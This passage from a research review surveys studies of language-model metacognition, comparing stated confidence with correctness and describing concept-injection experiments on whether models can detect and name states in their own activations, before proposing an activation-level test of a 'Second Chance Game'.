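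Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the answer from the decision. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that a decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and either committed to it, in which case a fictitious user would receive it, or replaced it with "I don't know." Kumaran measured how well each confidence signal predicted the decision and how well it predicted whether the answer was right, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance:

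gap = score for predicting the decision − score for predicting correctness

Across eight models, half of them reasoning models, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for token probabilities. A model's stated confidence is therefore a better guide to whether it will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right.

Stated confidence seems to include a readiness to commit that has little to do with the evidence for the answer. Such a gap doesn't show this on its own, because if a model withdraws every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its decisions perfectly even if they only roughly estimate correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for in the four non-reasoning models. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49.

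This readiness appeared in Gemma 4 31B before the model had seen the option to withdraw. Kumaran used the model's internal activity just after it had answered to predict the later decision with a score of 0.94, but could predict correctness with a score of only 0.66. Delegation could therefore agree closely with stated confidence even in a model that judges its own answers poorly, which is a good reason to compare delegation with correctness, as Ackerman did.

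*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) tested 12 leading models and 460 people on the same seven tasks, which cover monitoring uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Most of the models produced usable confidence signals but acted on them badly. Only one combined good calibration with sensible betting, and models with high accuracy routinely approved their own errors. People also failed to act on what they knew, but they were too averse to losses, whereas the models were overconfident. People were clearly better at only one task, noticing that a question needed clarification. The published summary does not give scores for individual models or tasks, so the size of these differences is unclear.

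Petrova and colleagues found that accuracy did not predict these abilities, which is hard to reconcile with Ackerman's finding that newer and stronger models delegate better. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) even reports that, among 20 leading models, the most accurate tended to be the worst at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Some models kept nearly all their answers, some withdrew nearly all of them, and others were selective. These differences, and differences in which models each study included, could easily hide or create a trend between accuracy and self-knowledge.

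Cacioli also compared how well models judged answers they had already given with how well they regulated their behaviour in advance. The correlation was only 0.17, which suggests that these are separate abilities. But with only 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.6. Ackerman's two games involved 17 models, and only 12 versions took the strategy tests, so a comparison between the two games is at least as uncertain.

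## Evidence from inside the model: detecting a state and identifying it

Two models can avoid their earlier wrong answers equally often for different reasons, and behavioural tests don't show what happened between the question and the answer. Researchers with a model's weights can study this more directly by recording and changing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

A model computes these numbers in layers, typically several dozen. Each layer adds something to a long list of numbers for each token, and the list after the last layer determines the scores for the next token. Patterns in these lists correspond to concepts. A model reading about bread has slightly different activations from one reading about volcanoes. If an experimenter adds that difference to the model's activations in another conversation, the model becomes more likely to talk about bread.

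### Injecting a concept

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used such patterns to test whether models can report on their own states. The method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, concept injection, has four steps:

1. The experimenter prompts the model with "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the reply.
2. They repeat this with many other words and subtract the average from the result for bread. The remainder is a vector, a list of numbers that stands for bread.
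3. In a new conversation, they tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network. They ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, they add the vector to its activations at the same layer.

The addition itself is simple:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model cannot detect an injection by reading it. But if the model had already written "bread" for no apparent reason, it could infer the injection from its own reply. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly.

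Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. When Lindsey injected nothing, Anthropic's released models made no false alarms in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

Weak injections often went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the replies incoherent. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then remarked that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. A state can therefore influence a model's answer without the model being able to report it.

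### Noticing without naming

Lindsey's measure combines two achievements, noticing an injection and naming the concept. Two studies from March 2026 separate them.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives each model's best results across injection layers, counting only coherent replies.

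| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Also named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms with nothing injected | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the experimenters had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, when a model names the concept correctly, it does so because the injection itself makes it more likely to say that word.

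Three further results fit this explanation. When the experimenters planted the concept word in the model's earlier reply, its rate of correct naming rose more than its detection rate. When they stopped injecting before the reply began, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often. Qwen's wrong guesses also came earlier than its correct ones, around the 12th word of its reply rather than between the 15th and the 43rd on average, depending on the layer. The model seems to guess "apple" unless the injected vector has time to push it towards another word.

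The detection rates probably overstate how often the models detected an injection. At many layers, an injection made them answer yes about as often when asked whether *another* model had received a thought as when asked about themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen answered yes in 29% of cases when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so a bias towards yes does not explain all of the detection.

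*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looks for the components responsible for detection, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. It identifies a group of internal features, called gates, that push the model towards answering "No". An injected vector activates many other features that reduce the gates' activity, and the model can then answer "Yes".

To measure naming separately, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply so that it reported a thought and the model only had to say what the thought was about. They then reset the gates to the level they have without an injection but left the injected vector in place.

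| | Gates left alone | Gates reset |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports an injected thought | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Model names the concept when made to guess | 57.7% | 46.2% |

Resetting the gates removed about three-quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names. Detection and naming therefore depend on largely different components, although the drop in naming suggests some overlap. The injection layer also affected them differently, with detection best for injections in the middle layers and naming improving towards the later ones.

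A model may have the information even when its detection rate is low. The researchers also removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, because post-training may teach models to deny having thoughts. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. A model's failure to avoid an old answer could similarly come from a trained habit rather than missing information.

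### An injected word is not an answer

Detecting an injection resembles knowing *that* one knows, and naming the injected concept resembles knowing *what* one knows. In both cases, a judgement about a state is separate from the content of that state. The mechanisms could also be similar, since a signal that something is unusual need not contain the concept, just as a signal that tracks entropy need not contain the answer, such as the letter C.

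But a model that detects an injected thought has only noticed a disturbance, which is very different from judging that it can answer a question. The experimenter also adds that disturbance from outside, whereas a preference for the Don arises as the model processes the river question. That preference need not be unusual in any way, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies might be useless in a second-chance task.

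Naming an injected concept also differs from avoiding a wrong answer. Adding the vector for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread", so it can name the concept just by saying the word that has become more likely. The equivalent on the river question is to say "the Don" again. A closer comparison would be to tell the model to name any word except the injected one, which would require it to use the concept without saying it.

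Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model recognises its own answer. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model about it, and the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the model's activations at a point before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to check a word in its reply against what it was computing beforehand.

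In the Second Chance Game, the model has nothing comparable to check, because the activations behind its baseline answer are gone.

### Ordinary processing or a second process

Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass the injection test just by noticing that something is odd. In May 2026 they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a certain concept. They argue that a model that monitors its own states should be able to tell such a prompt from an injected thought.

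The models tested could not tell injected thoughts from manipulated prompts. Given only the options "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B labelled many of the manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. With "manipulated prompt" as a third option, it did little better than guessing. Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen2.5-72B hardly detected either kind of manipulation.

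The first result is weak because a model that detected the strange prompt had no accurate option to choose. The second is more damaging, although Singh and colleagues concede that some prompts may produce nearly the same activations as an injection. No model could distinguish those prompts from an injection using only its activations.

More basically, they demand evidence of a second-order process, which takes a separate computation in the model as its input. Purely behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence, but an intervention might, if it disrupts a model's reports about its behaviour and leaves the behaviour intact.

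Zou, Sun and colleagues provide a partial reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026). They showed three small open models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". The models gave the correct label in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten.

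The researchers traced these answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In each model, a group of 32 heads largely controlled whether the model reported a change, and one or two later heads largely controlled which position it gave. When the researchers reset the 32 heads to their uninjected state, the models often answered "none" even though the later heads still carried the position. The researchers also gave the 32 heads activations from an injection at one position and the later heads activations from an injection at another. The models then named the later heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the 32 heads' position in 3% to 5%.

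Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. The models reported these no more often than they reported an injection when there was none, which is evidence against a mechanism that responds to any large disturbance. But the comparison is somewhat unfair because the random vectors were not selected. For the concept vectors, the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best and kept the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately.

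A November study casts more doubt on that conclusion. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which it was. With strong injections in the first layer, a version of the model without post-training answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Half of the trials used random vectors. Even if the model got every concept trial right, it must have got at least 79% of the random ones right too:

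2 × 89.6% − 100% = 79.2%

The model had no option to answer "none", so this shows only that it could locate random disturbances, not that it would have reported them unprompted.

Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to find the altered sentence. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model was still guessing. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. An injection evidently leaves traces that are easy to find, so a model could report the injection's location without having general access to its own computation.

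*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) uses no injections. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters. For example, Gregor Samsa might choose between washing machines according to hidden weights for noise, price and three other attributes. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights it was using. It had not been trained to answer this question, and it could not work out the answer from common sense because the researchers had picked the weights at random.

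Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers then compared 32 models that reported their weights accurately with 32 that did not. They scored how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others.

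To test whether the overlap mattered, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts most important for one task and tested the model on the other. To recover the same share of the effect, the accurate models needed only a twelfth to an eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones. The accurate models' reports therefore seem to depend on what drives their choices, rather than being correct by coincidence. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap considerably, so the method distinguishes groups of models better than individual ones.

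These findings still don't meet Singh and colleagues' requirement that the reporting process be distinct from the process it reports on. Atkinson and colleagues look for machinery that behaviour and reports share. A model could have both shared machinery and a separate reporting process, if that process drew on the same stored preferences, but sharing would also be expected from ordinary processing. Zou and colleagues do find separate components, but these separate two parts of a report rather than the report from the behaviour it describes. The objection therefore largely stands, although it is harder to maintain that the reports are unrelated to the states they describe.

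### An internal test of second-chance answering

No published study appears to have examined a model's activations during the Second Chance Game. Ackerman's tests use only answers and token probabilities. An internal study would have to show that the model represents its earlier answer and then suppresses it, and that blocking the representation eliminates the change.

The first step is to find the Don in the activations before the model answers. A probe could do this, but its success would be little evidence that the model uses this information. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models whether their computation had been altered, and none did better than chance. Yet in the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the alterations, a probe detected the alterations from the same activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. The activations therefore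 contained information that the models did not use in their answers.

A probe might also detect only that the model is about to answer "the Don", which it would do in the neutral control too. The experimenter should therefore use questions on which the model repeats its baseline answer in the neutral control, and reorder the options in some of them. The representation should still identify the Don when it is listed under a new letter.

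The second step is to show that this representation starts out strong and loses its influence in later layers, but only in the game, not in the neutral control. Researchers can estimate which token a model favours at an intermediate layer by applying the final scoring step there. Lederman and Mahowald did this on trials where the models denied detecting an injection. In the middle layers, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more probable relative to "no" than in trials without an injection, but the late layers reversed this. A similar rise and fall for the Don would be good evidence of suppression.

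The suppression may well be incomplete. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while *not* thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models represented the word less strongly than when told to think about it, but more strongly than when it wasn't mentioned. Similarly incomplete suppression in the Second Chance Game might explain why models so often repeat answers they should avoid.

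The third step is the hardest to interpret. If the experimenter erases the Don completely, the model will give a different answer because it no longer favours the Don. The intervention therefore has to stop the model from treating the Don as the answer to avoid, without changing its preference for the Don. The model should then answer "the Don" again, much as it does in the neutral control. Replacing the representation of the Don with that of another river, as Zou and colleagues did with positions, would be even more convincing.

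| Intervention during the game | If the model avoids a represented answer | If it only chooses more erratically |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tends to avoid the Don | Sometimes changes its answer |
| Block the Don as the answer to avoid | Usually says the Don | Changes about as often as before |
| Put the Dnieper in its place | Avoids the Dnieper and is free to say the Don | Changes about as often as before |

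The result could use Ackerman's normalised lift:

share of lift removed = 1 − (lift with the block / lift without it)

Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral control and 50% in the game, which is a lift of 0.375. If the block reduces the game rate to 26% and leaves the neutral rate at 20%, the lift falls to 0.075, a reduction of 80%. Blocking a random pattern of the same size should have little effect.

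The block should also leave the model able to answer ordinary questions as well as before. It would then disrupt the model's use of its earlier answer without disrupting the process that produces answers, which is close to the evidence Singh and colleagues ask for. The model might still be avoiding the usual mistake rather than its own, so the experiment should include the message about another model's answer.

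The models that passed all of Ackerman's behavioural tests, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, do not have public weights, so only OpenAI could run this test on them. Qwen 3 is a more practical choice because its weights are public, and the test could settle whether its lift came from noise or from partly avoiding its old answers. Blocking the representation should reduce the lift only if the model was partly avoiding those answers.
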